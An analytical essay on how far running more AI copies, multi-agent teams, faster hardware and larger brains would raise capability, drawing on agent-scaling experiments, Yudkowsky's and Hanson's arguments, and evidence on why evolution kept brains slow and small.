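After a company trains a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. We can estimate how many copies from two rules of thumb. To process one token, a model with N active weights does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N FLOP. In training, the backward pass through the layers takes about twice as much compute as this forward pass, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND FLOP for D tokens.

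Take a model trained on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10¹³) in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The chips must have delivered

6N × 2 × 10¹³ / (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁷ × N FLOP per second.

At 2N FLOP per token, the same chips could generate about 7.7 million tokens a second, enough for about 150,000 streams at 50 tokens a second each. Model size cancels out, because a model that takes twice as much computation to run also took twice as much to train.

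With ten times the chips, the company could run about 1.5 million copies of the same model. If it first trained a successor with 3.2 times the weights on 3.2 times the data, the successor would be better, but the company could run only about 490,000 copies of it, about a third as many.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a larger number in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. For the formula to give even one million streams at 50 tokens a second, the developer would have to train on about 130 trillion tokens in 90 days, or own six or seven times as many chips as the training run used.

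The calculation is idealized. Most importantly, it leaves out memory limits, which make chips much less efficient at generating text than at training. If generation ran at a fifth of the efficiency of training, the 150,000 streams would shrink to 30,000. The figure of 2N also leaves out the computation needed to use each stream's stored data about earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text.

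Agents also read far more than they write. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment in early 2026 in which a team of agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. If reading a token took as much computation as writing one, the cluster could support only about 10,000 such agents. The true number is higher because much of what an agent reads is text it has already processed, and the machine can store and reuse the results.

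Other omissions work in the opposite direction. A developer needs chips for reinforcement learning, experiments and failed runs as well as for the final run, so it usually owns more chips than the formula assumes. A stream can also run all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job works, so 150,000 streams put in the hours of about 630,000 people. How much work they would complete depends on how many tokens they need for each task.

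A company doesn't have to use every copy it could run. Sotala, following Hanson, argued that owners will add copies of a digital worker until the last one earns no more than its hardware costs. For unrelated jobs, such as answering customers' questions, ten times the copies can do ten times the work, so owners may add many copies before reaching that point. On a single project, how soon they reach it depends on how well the copies work together.

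### When a team does worse than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, team design and test. In some teams a coordinator handed out the work. In others the agents debated as equals, did both, or worked separately and had their answers joined at the end. Each team shared the computing budget that a single agent had to itself. The average scores were:

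| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Using a computer terminal | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but that average includes an 81% improvement in finance and a 70% drop in planning. A financial question is easy to split because one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings and a third can study its operations, while a coordinator combines what they find. In the planning task, an agent makes an object in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. Teams split this short chain into separate jobs, some unnecessary,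 and used up their budget on messages.

The worst results come partly from a crude design. The agents that worked separately could not correct one another, and nobody compared their answers before combining them. Even the best design did much worse than one agent at planning, so better coordination does not remove the problem.

Talking takes up more of a team's time as the team grows. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns a team of n agents takes as

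turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

By this formula, three agents take about 24 turns and ten take about 157, though the largest teams they tested had nine agents. They concluded that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once the team has more than three or four members.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose and then fell as more agents took turns in a shared discussion. On abstract algebra, one older open model was right 61% of the time with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the difference between four agents and eight is four answers out of 51. The smaller models tested did worse in teams than alone.

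Experiments that fix the total compute are the right test for a company deciding how to divide the chips it already has. But a company with ten times the chips can give every agent a full compute budget, and teams of agents do better in experiments that allow this.

### Teams whose budget grows

*Agensh* (2026), the largest controlled comparison of this kind, gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild complex pieces of software. A single agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, compared with 20.7% for eight agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. On one program, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024, a gain of about 2.4 points per doubling up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that.

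These teams did more in the same six hours, but they also used up to a thousand times as much agent time. We can't tell from this comparison whether one agent with 128 times as long would have caught up. That hardly matters to a company with a deadline and spare chips, but it means the comparison can't establish that more copies can do what one copy never could.

When agents work separately, the gain from adding more shrinks quickly. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that 20 separate agents give 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100. Between 10 and 20 agents, each added agent raised the score by 0.64% when all worked separately and by 1.27% when they worked in teams that could communicate. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than one large team or 100 separate agents. At equal cost, teams of ten copies of a small open model outperformed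 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, so more copies can sometimes make up for a weaker model.

The benefit of adding agents also depends on the work they do. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent directed between two and 16 workers that ran a cheaper model. Two workers that helped with planning raised the score by 3.2%, and 16 raised it by 7.1%. Workers that wrote or checked code helped more when their number rose from two to four, but adding more brought no further gain.

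Stronger models may gain less from working in teams. Kim and colleagues' most robust result was that teams seldom helped on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings. Vals AI suggests raising the reasoning effort as an alternative to adding agents. There is less evidence on longer tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 in teams of one to 100 on 24-hour tasks, where scores kept rising with team size, but by less and less.

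Total output can also rise while efficiency falls. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed one another's help to finish their tasks, and helping had no downside for them. Most models finished more tasks in total with 20 agents than with 10. But the measured efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro's teams fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and that of o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%, because agents were slow to answer requests and hand in finished work.

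### Reorganising the work

*Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams of language models follow the same laws as any group of computers working together, and that the structure of the task limits a team's performance. The software company Cursor ran into one of these limits when its agents shared a task list that only one agent could change at a time. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. By Amdahl's law, twenty agents would be slowed this much if 30% to 47% of the work had to be done one piece at a time.

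With the locks gone but nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then assigned some agents to plan and others to carry out single tasks without considering the rest. Hundreds of agents could now work on the same code, and in about a week they wrote over a million lines of a new web browser.

Carlini's team of 16 agents met a different obstacle while writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. At first each agent could pick a different failed test and fix it. Then they tried to compile the Linux operating system, which was one giant task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so the team did no better than one agent. Carlini then had GCC, an existing compiler, handle most of the files and left a different random selection to each agent. The agents now met different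 bugs and could work in parallel again. In two weeks, for about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux.

In September 2026, a researcher and dozens of agents at Anthropic finished a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. This took 11 days and about 6 billion tokens. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then repeated the work in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, with a third of the tokens.

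The number of agents explains only part of that speed-up. The second team also ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions it needed and 47 results that the first team had already proved. Its agents wrote about 2 million tokens each, an average of 19 a second, which is well below the usual speed of a leading model. They presumably spent much of the time waiting for the computer to check proofs. Still, a thousand agents worked on one proof for more than a day without human direction, using little more than a shared database and one lead agent.

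### Why more scientists may add so little

Human research is the obvious precedent for a large population of AI researchers. Yudkowsky thought it gets poor returns from adding people mostly because of human institutions, which AIs might escape. If Max Planck was right that new theories win only when their opponents die, adding researchers won't make a field accept them sooner. Yudkowsky also wondered why a company of ten people often seems as innovative as one of ten thousand. He guessed that an organisation has room for only a few people who feel important, and that the rest stop trying. He admitted that this guess was not very plausible and that the sociology of science was not his field.

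Other losses are easier to confirm. Every scientist spends years learning what others already know, sleeps, applies for money, and shares ideas through speech and writing. By a crude count, the brains of seven billion people together perform about 10²⁶ operations a second. Yudkowsky argued that any one scientific problem gets so little of this that a well-funded AI project might be able to buy the equivalent.

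Yudkowsky's main illustration was Kasparov's match against the World Team. Five advisers, four of them young chess stars, helped the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. By his estimate, the voters had about 10¹⁸ synapses and Kasparov had 10¹⁴, yet Kasparov won. Yudkowsky acknowledged that most voters were too weak to contribute much. But people can't copy a champion's skill into 5,000 heads, as AIs can. A player who had half analysed a position also couldn't pass that state of mind to a hundred others to work out the variations.

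Yudkowsky later wrote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum, which weakens the evidence "substantially" because he would have had the team's analysis as well as his own. The match still shows that voting and a forum did not make thousands of players as strong as a champion, but it is no longer evidence that one brain beat thousands without their help.

Today's models have some of the advantages Yudkowsky described. Every copy has the full skill of the model from the start. An operator can also copy a half-finished piece of reasoning, together with the model's notes on it, and start a hundred streams from that point. Combining the results is harder, because the agents usually have to write them down for another agent to read, much as human scientists do.

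### Whether copies would meet the same limit

Yudkowsky accepted that if the limit lies in research itself, AIs spreading onto new hardware could not do much better than human scientists working in parallel. He considered both the dependence of discoveries on earlier ones and the possibility that problems are getting harder about as fast as fields add people.

There is good evidence that problems get harder. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky doubted this kind of explanation for science as a whole, because no one coordinates hiring to exactly offset the growing difficulty. But chipmakers plan their progress years ahead and may hire to match the plan, as he accepted in Intel's case.

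Economists often model crowding by assuming that the rate of progress grows as R^λ, where R is the number of researchers and λ is between 0 and 1. With ten times the researchers, progress is ten times as fast if λ is 1, 3.2 times as fast if it is 0.5, and only 1.6 times as fast if it is 0.2. Bloom's result does not determine λ, because steady progress from a growing workforce could come from crowding, from harder problems or from both. Harder problems would slow the progress of a growing population of AI copies over the years, but a sudden tenfold increase in copies could still cause a large jump in the rate of progress, unless crowding was severe.

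The futurist Naam (2026) expects the jump to be small. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that adding agents solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, and that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found. He also notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. The number of experiments is not a fair measure of progress, because each experiment also needs its own chips, which more tokens do not supply, so these figures do not establish the λ of about 0.1 that they would otherwise imply.

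The agent studies mostly fit Naam's view, but few of them could have contradicted it. *Agensh* and the work on Fermat's Last Theorem show teams getting further or finishing sooner, but neither includes a test of what one agent could do with no time limit. The largest projects at AI companies also lack this comparison. In one of them, according to *Avalon-M1*, researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents would attempt and carried insights between groups, but nobody tried a single agent for comparison.

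*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tests research more directly. Four agents working in parallel did 21% better than one on a puzzle from a programming contest, but no better than one on an AI research task. Letting agents communicate helped on some tasks, but their progress still levelled off. One team gained only 1.4% from another 30 proposals per agent. Teams improved again after discarding their working history, which suggests that the agents had become stuck in their own earlier ideas. Planck complained that scientists also cling to old ideas, but an operator can clear an agent's history at once.

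The successes at Cursor and Anthropic also support Yudkowsky. When twenty agents worked no faster than three, their developers took only weeks to redesign the agents' whole organisation, which no scientific field has done. But Carlini could divide the Linux problem among agents only because GCC could already compile the rest of the files correctly. An open scientific question has no existing solution to fill in the parts that other agents haven't solved yet.

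## Why evolution did not build faster or much larger brains

Animals have had nervous systems for more than half a billion years, so natural selection has had a long time to produce faster or larger brains if they are as useful as the arguments about AI imply. Yet human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and a human brain has a volume of only about 1.3 litres. Extra speed and size may be less useful than they seem, or they may be useful but either require too much energy for an animal or be impossible to evolve.

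### A test for improving on nature

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed that anyone suggesting a drug or other treatment to improve healthy people should ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the treatment probably has a hidden drawback.

Evolution may not have produced a trait that would be useful today because conditions were different. Human bodies are adapted to life on the African savannah, where food was often scarce, so a trait that burns more calories may have been harmful then but not now. Evolution may also have had no way to produce the trait, because it lacked the materials or would have had to pass through stages that made the animal worse off. Finally, natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and people may want a trait for other reasons. Bostrom and Sandberg compare someone modifying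 the body for such reasons to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could turn one into a crude rain collector.

An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), gives silicon chips as an example of something evolution could probably never have made, however useful they would be to a brain. It adds that if evolution could have achieved the same effect by other means, the question of why it didn't remains open. The lack of silicon in animals therefore doesn't explain why neurons are not ten times faster or why heads are not twice as large, and each of these needs its own explanation.

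### Why neurons are slow

A neuron signals by letting sodium ions flow in through its membrane, which produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along the axon, a thin fibre that leads to other neurons. Molecular pumps then use ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells, to push the sodium back out.

Spikes travel at about jogging pace in much of the brain. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* reports a median speed of 2.7 metres a second in short fibres of the human cortex. At that speed, a spike takes about 15 milliseconds to cover the 4 centimetres between the areas that handle movement and touch. Passing the signal to the next neuron adds only about one millisecond.

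Thicker axons carry signals faster. In axons insulated with myelin, a fatty coating, speed rises in proportion to diameter, as *Myelinated axon physiology and regulation of neural circuit function* explains. A myelinated axon a hundredth of a millimetre wide carries signals at about 50 metres a second. Without myelin, speed rises only with the square root of the diameter. Squid have no myelin, so they need an axon up to a millimetre wide to reach about 25 metres a second.

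An axon that is twice as wide takes up four times the space. White matter, the tissue made up of long-distance axons, fills about 40% of the human brain. To carry signals ten times as fast, all those axons would have to be ten times as wide. They would then take up a hundred times the space, and the brain would have about 40 times the volume. It would also be more than three times as wide, so signals would have further to travel and would only arrive in about a third of the time, not a tenth.

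Brains therefore have a few thick axons and many thin ones. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* found human axons up to 9 thousandths of a millimetre wide, which can carry a signal 15 centimetres in about 5 milliseconds. The median width is between 0.6 and 1 thousandth of a millimetre, according to *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing*. Perge, Niven and colleagues (2012) also calculated, in *Why Do Axons Differ in Caliber?*, that doubling an axon's information rate would more than quadruple its volume and energy use. They concluded that axons send information at the lowest rate the brain can accept.

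Neurons also use more energy when they fire more often. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports that neurons fire 1.5 to 4 times a second on average, far below the peak of 200, and that each spike uses about 120 million ATP molecules. In rodents, spikes use about 20% of the energy consumed by grey matter, the tissue that contains neurons' cell bodies, and their effects on other neurons use another 50%. In the simulated neurons of *Average firing rate rather than temporal pattern determines metabolic cost of activity*, energy use rose linearly with the firing rate.

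If every neuron fired ten times as often, the 70% of the brain's energy use that depends on spikes would grow tenfold, and the brain would need 7.3 times as much energy in total. The human brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so the person would need more than twice as much food. Almost all of the energy the brain uses ends up as heat. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* puts the brain's power at about 12 watts, so the blood would have to carry away nearly 90 watts from tissue that cannot safely warm by more than a few degrees.

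The exact amount of energy a spike uses is uncertain. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* uses a figure of 2.4 billion ATP molecules, twenty times higher, presumably because it includes the effects on other neurons. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a more recent review, reports that spikes use significantly less energy than older estimates assumed, because neurons let in only 25% more sodium than the theoretical minimum. This would make a faster brain easier to fuel, but it also means that evolution could save little more energy by making each spike more efficient.

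### How much an animal gains from thinking faster

An animal also has limited use for fast thinking. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how fast people process information in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. A champion who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or about 12 a second. Memory contests, laboratory tests and computer games mostly give results within a small factor of 10 bits a second.

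Zheng and Meister suggest that people can live with this rate of 10 bits a second because their ancestors occupied a niche where the world changes slowly enough. People need even that rate only in emergencies. Snails manage with a lower rate, but it is too low for crossing a road with traffic.

Slow bodies may also help explain why evolution did not build faster brains, though the measurements support this only partly. A hunter's legs take a large part of a second to change direction, so deciding in a thousandth of a second would hardly help. But contestants who solve a Rubik's Cube blindfolded spend about as long studying it as turning it, and Zheng and Meister argue that the balance would be very different if movement were the main limit. Perception and movement seem to be matched, as we would expect if selection stopped favoring faster perception once the muscles could not keep up. However,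 we would see the same match if something else limited both.

A single cortical neuron firing a few times a second transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person's behaviour, so slow neurons can't be the whole reason for the low rate. Zheng and Meister think the more important limit is that people pursue only one train of thought at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could follow many lines at once would have a powerful advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought may have inherited this limit from the first nervous systems, which steered small sea creatures towards food. A creature is in one place and can make only one move at a time. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the brain's circuits impose the limit.

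By Bostrom and Sandberg's test, slow neurons are poor evidence that speed has little value, though they aren't evidence that it has a lot of value either. Evolution could not make wires or optical fibres, and with the materials it had, extra speed required so much space and food that animals would have evolved speeds well below the most useful one.

### Why human brains are not larger

Size is different, because much larger brains do exist. A sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human's. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) cites a count of about 37 billion neurons in the pilot whale's cortex, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex. Evolution could evidently build a larger brain, so human ancestors must either have been unable to sustain one or have had little use for it.

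The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. In a newborn, according to Bostrom and Sandberg, the share is 60%, and mother and child compete for food. The baby's head also has to pass through a birth canal that upright walking has kept narrow. A baby could be born with a smaller head and finish growing later, but a longer childhood was very dangerous for most of human history. Plentiful food, caesarean sections and safer childhoods have since relaxed all these limits. Bostrom and Sandberg concluded that moderately increasing brain growth before birth would pass their test.

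A larger brain also needs disproportionately more wiring. If every neuron had a direct connection to every other, doubling the neurons would quadruple the connections. Brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to a smaller share of the others as they grow, but the wiring still takes up more and more space. White matter makes up 11% of a mouse's brain, 27% of a macaque's and 40% to 41% of a chimpanzee's or a human's, as *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* reports. Werbos and Wack cite a study of 59 mammal species in which

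white matter volume ∝ (grey matter volume)^1.23,

so ten times the grey matter comes with 17 times the white matter.

*Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) found that white matter grows much faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. By Werbos and Wack's exponents, a brain with ten times the neurons would need about a hundred times the white matter in a rodent but only 12 times in a primate. A better layout can therefore greatly reduce the white matter that a larger brain needs.

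People seem to have inherited that layout from other primates. In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected in a primate brain of its size. A brain built like a rodent's would have to weigh about 35 kilograms to hold as many. Chimpanzees and humans also have the same share of white matter, which further suggests that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain.

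This is some of the best evidence that size by itself matters, but it concerns the number of cells and the space they fill, and reveals little about how they connect or what they compute. Werbos and Wack describe one difference between the cells themselves. In nine of the ten mammal species studied, larger neurons pack more ion channels, the pores that let ions through, into each patch of membrane. Human neurons have far fewer than this rule predicts, so they use less energy. Werbos and Wack suggest that the saved energy supports more long-distance wiring, and that no group of mammals reached a new level of intelligence just by adding more of the same tissue. Much of their theory is speculative, including its ranking of brains into levels. The pilot whale does show that having many cortical neurons is not enough to produce technology, though whales also lack hands.

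Yudkowsky made a simpler argument that brain design matters. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging the *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, the change would probably have taken much less than five million years.

### What the growth of the human brain implies

Yudkowsky still drew a conclusion about brain size from the same history, starting from the idea that an animal can use ATP in any organ. If a little more energy would do more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection will move energy from the brain to the immune system until the last unit of energy brings the same benefit in both.

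Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that the same thinking takes 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. Selection could shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, keep it the same size and get more thinking, or enlarge it. If extra thinking were of little use, or extra neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink, because the saved energy would be more useful elsewhere in the body.

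Brains grew about fourfold while their algorithms were presumably improving. Yudkowsky inferred that extra neurons must have kept adding useful thinking, and that this thinking must have kept increasing the number of descendants. A similar effect in economics is the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting may lead people to buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

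If this is right, better algorithms and more hardware can increase each other's value. A better algorithm is worth more on a larger brain, just as an innovation that makes every process 1% better is worth more to a large company than to a small one. Yudkowsky thought an AI might enter a self-reinforcing rise in intelligence just by getting vastly more computing power, but he saw no way to estimate how likely that was. He was more confident in the weaker claim that the evolutionary record contradicts any theory in which every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, since human intelligence did not need a hundredfold larger brain.

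The inference is reasonable, but brains could also have grown for other reasons. If cooking and meat made energy easier to get, selection would have favoured a larger brain even with the same algorithms. That would still mean that extra brain tissue was worth the energy it used, but not that better algorithms had made it more useful. Competition between people could also have driven the growth. Bostrom and colleagues describe how peacocks keep their extravagant tails because any male with a modest one loses mates, although the species would be better off without them. If people's ancestors used their brains mainly to outwit one another, a larger brain could have greatly benefited each individual while doing little for the group.

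Yudkowsky listed several reservations of his own. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Some people have unusually large heads, and their mothers survived the birth, so the birth canal does not seem to strictly prevent slightly larger brains. He concluded that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolutionary history. The returns to larger brains may have levelled off, at least at human size.

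Evolution may not have built faster or much larger brains because extra thinking added less and less to survival, even if each extra neuron still added as much thinking. John von Neumann, for example, had extraordinary ability but only one child. An engineer building an AI cares about the thinking itself, and the fossil record cannot show whether its survival value declined or the amount added by each neuron did. Evolution is also slow. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, roughly as long as modern humans have existed.

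### Brain size and test scores among people

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Bostrom and Sandberg used a correlation of about 0.33 in 2008 and raised it to 0.4 in the 2021 version of their paper. In 2022, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined studies of more than 26,000 people and found a lower correlation of about 0.24.

Part of any correlation between brain size and test scores could come from childhood nutrition or disease, which affect both. Comparing siblings removes many of these differences, because siblings usually share a home and a family income. Small early studies found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. In 2019, James Lee and colleagues did find this tendency in a sample of about a thousand people, with a correlation of 0.18. Differences between families therefore probably don't explain the whole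 link.

Brain volume typically varies by about 10% from the average, and test scores by 15 points. A brain 10% larger than average therefore goes with about 3.6 extra points if the correlation is 0.24, or 2.7 if it is 0.18. A brain 25% larger would go with seven to nine extra points. Yudkowsky observed that some people already have brains that large, so an increase of that size doesn't automatically produce superintelligence. Von Neumann's brain was not even twice the usual size, so other differences between people must matter far more than brain size.

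These small effects are weak evidence about much larger changes. Nobody has a brain four times the normal size, and the rest of the design would have evolved along with a larger brain. But the correlation is evidence against the claim that a modest amount of extra hardware, with nothing else changed, would make a human mind much more capable.

### How much credit belongs to culture

The case for large returns to brain size usually begins with how much more people have achieved than chimpanzees. Hanson credited that advantage mainly to culture, and the much larger human population may also explain part of it. Yudkowsky compared dividing the credit to working out which investments produced a 20% return. If the shares earned more of it, the bonds must have earned less. Likewise, the more of the moon landing one attributes to writing and large populations, the less one can attribute to larger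 brains.

The timing of technological progress favours culture as the explanation. Anatomically modern humans are about 200,000 years old, but the Sumerians invented writing only around 3200 BC, and nearly all advanced technology came later. Werbos and Wack point out that average IQ rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, although the brain did not change biologically. By the correlations above, that rise is several times the IQ difference associated with a 25% larger brain.

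If learning from others was a threshold that humans crossed once, larger machine minds may not bring a similar gain. Yudkowsky illustrated this by comparing populations that pass on different shares of what they know. A thousand individuals who pass on 1% might achieve more than a hundred million who pass on nothing. But a thousand who pass on everything might still achieve less than a hundred million who pass on 1%, so most of the benefit would have come from going from passing on nothing to passing on 1%.

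Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that humans were already almost all the way across such a threshold. After speech and writing, the printing press brought further benefits from sharing knowledge, and the industrial revolution followed. People still cannot copy a skill from one head to another. He also argued that communication and individual ability depend on each other, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills perfectly would probably still never understand linear algebra.

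Both explanations can be right, and culture may be the reason larger brains were an advantage. A greater capacity to learn is more useful when there is more to learn from other people. The growth of the human brain would then be good evidence that learning capacity is valuable in a group with a store of knowledge, but weaker evidence for what one larger brain could discover alone. Language models start with a large part of that store from their training text, so they are more like a brain in such a group than one working alone.

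### Whether the brain is already near physical limits

Evolution may also have stopped improving the brain because there was little left to improve. The engineer Jacob Cannell argued this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a reply to Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Yudkowsky reasoned that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres after every spike. He contrasted neurons with the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be nearly 100% efficient but which evolution has been refining for over 1.5 billion years.

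Cannell distinguishes two meanings of efficiency. A machine is at its thermodynamic limit if the laws of physics don't allow it to use less energy. It is on its Pareto frontier if it can't be improved in one respect, such as energy use, without getting worse in another, such as size, speed or reliability. A good car is far from the thermodynamic limit, but its designers may be unable to make it lighter without making it less safe. Cannell argues that the brain is close to its Pareto frontier, however far it is from the thermodynamic limit.

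Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would reduce this to 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit), so each operation would use only about 34 times that minimum. Cannell argues that this is too little to perform such a complicated operation reliably. Computers that never erase information could in principle use less, but they would be slower, larger or more easily disturbed by noise.

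The new measurements of sodium flow fit this view, since they show that neurons produce spikes with little waste. They don't show that spikes are an efficient way to compute, because evolution could have refined a poor method if a better one needs materials that cells can't make.

Cannell's claim is also about how much computation a brain gets from each watt, and AI developers can use more watts. By Cannell's figures, a GPU performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and high-end models draw about 700 watts. The brain performs 7 to 700 times as many operations per watt, depending on how one counts its operations. Yet machines built from such chips solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which no person had managed, without matching the brain's energy efficiency.

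Yudkowsky and Cannell also disagree about speed. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that can perform a billion serial operations per second can build intelligence with fewer total operations than one limited to a hundred per second, because parallel operations can't always replace serial ones. Cannell replied that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it performs one operation at a time, and that successful AI systems are highly parallel, like the brain.

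Cannell was right about the parallel design that won, but parallel machines can still be faster than brains at each step. By the rough count given earlier, the fastest service for a leading language model runs through layers several hundred times as fast as a neuron fires. This is consistent with Cannell's account, in which brains give up speed to save energy, because a machine can use more energy to run faster. His conclusion counts more strongly against the idea that a new AI could quickly redesign its hardware to get a millionfold improvement without any trade-off.

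He also doubted that software could provide this improvement. Evolution tested circuits for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in distantly related animals, and AI researchers then arrived at neural networks too. This makes a radically better general method less likely, but does not rule out large gains on particular tasks. For example, most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, but a pocket calculator can do it with a tiny fraction of the brain's power. Cannell accepts that small, specialised networks beat the brain at Go, and explains that the game is too simple to need most of a brain.

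### The limits that return in computers

A larger brain would have made birth harder for our ancestors, required more energy, and put children at greater risk of starvation. These were among the main reasons why its disadvantages outweighed its benefits. Computers don't face these limits, since they can draw energy from a power station and their owners can add hardware after they start work. Our ancestors' failure to evolve larger brains is therefore little evidence of how much an AI would gain from more hardware.

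Energy and heat still matter for AI hardware, at a much larger scale. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares the brain's 12 watts with the 21 million watts used by Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer. That is as much power as 1.75 million brains use. A company can buy that much power, which no animal could get from food, but it has to build the power supply and remove the heat.

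Moving information takes a lot of energy in both brains and computers. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites an estimate that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports a far larger difference in chips, where fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. White matter and data centre cables both serve to move information, and in both cases the wiring can use more energy than the parts it connects.

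Signal delay also limits the size of a brain whose parts must communicate quickly. In the passage published by AI Impacts, Bostrom calculated how large a mind could be if a signal had to reach any part of it and come back within 10 milliseconds. With the fastest axons, which carry signals at 120 metres a second, it could fill about 0.11 cubic metres, a sphere 60 centimetres wide. With signals travelling at the speed of light, it could be the size of a dwarf planet.

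But that comparison assumes the electronic mind can wait as long for its signals as a brain does. If it thinks a thousand times faster and can wait only a thousandth as long, it can be at most 1.5 kilometres wide. At a million times the speed, the limit is 1.5 metres. The brain's thickest cortical axons carry a signal about 15 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds between spikes of a neuron firing 200 times a second. Light also travels 15 centimetres in one tick of a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second, so a computer in which every signal between parts had to arrive within one tick could be no larger than a brain.

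## Why engineers have not already taken the gains

Engineers don't work under the limits that kept brains small and slow. If speed and hardware make AI much more capable, developers have already had a strong reason to pursue those gains. Anyone who expects a future AI to make them suddenly has to explain why developers haven't made them already.

### How fast the hardware has grown

Developers have largely been taking the gains. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers ran more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since.

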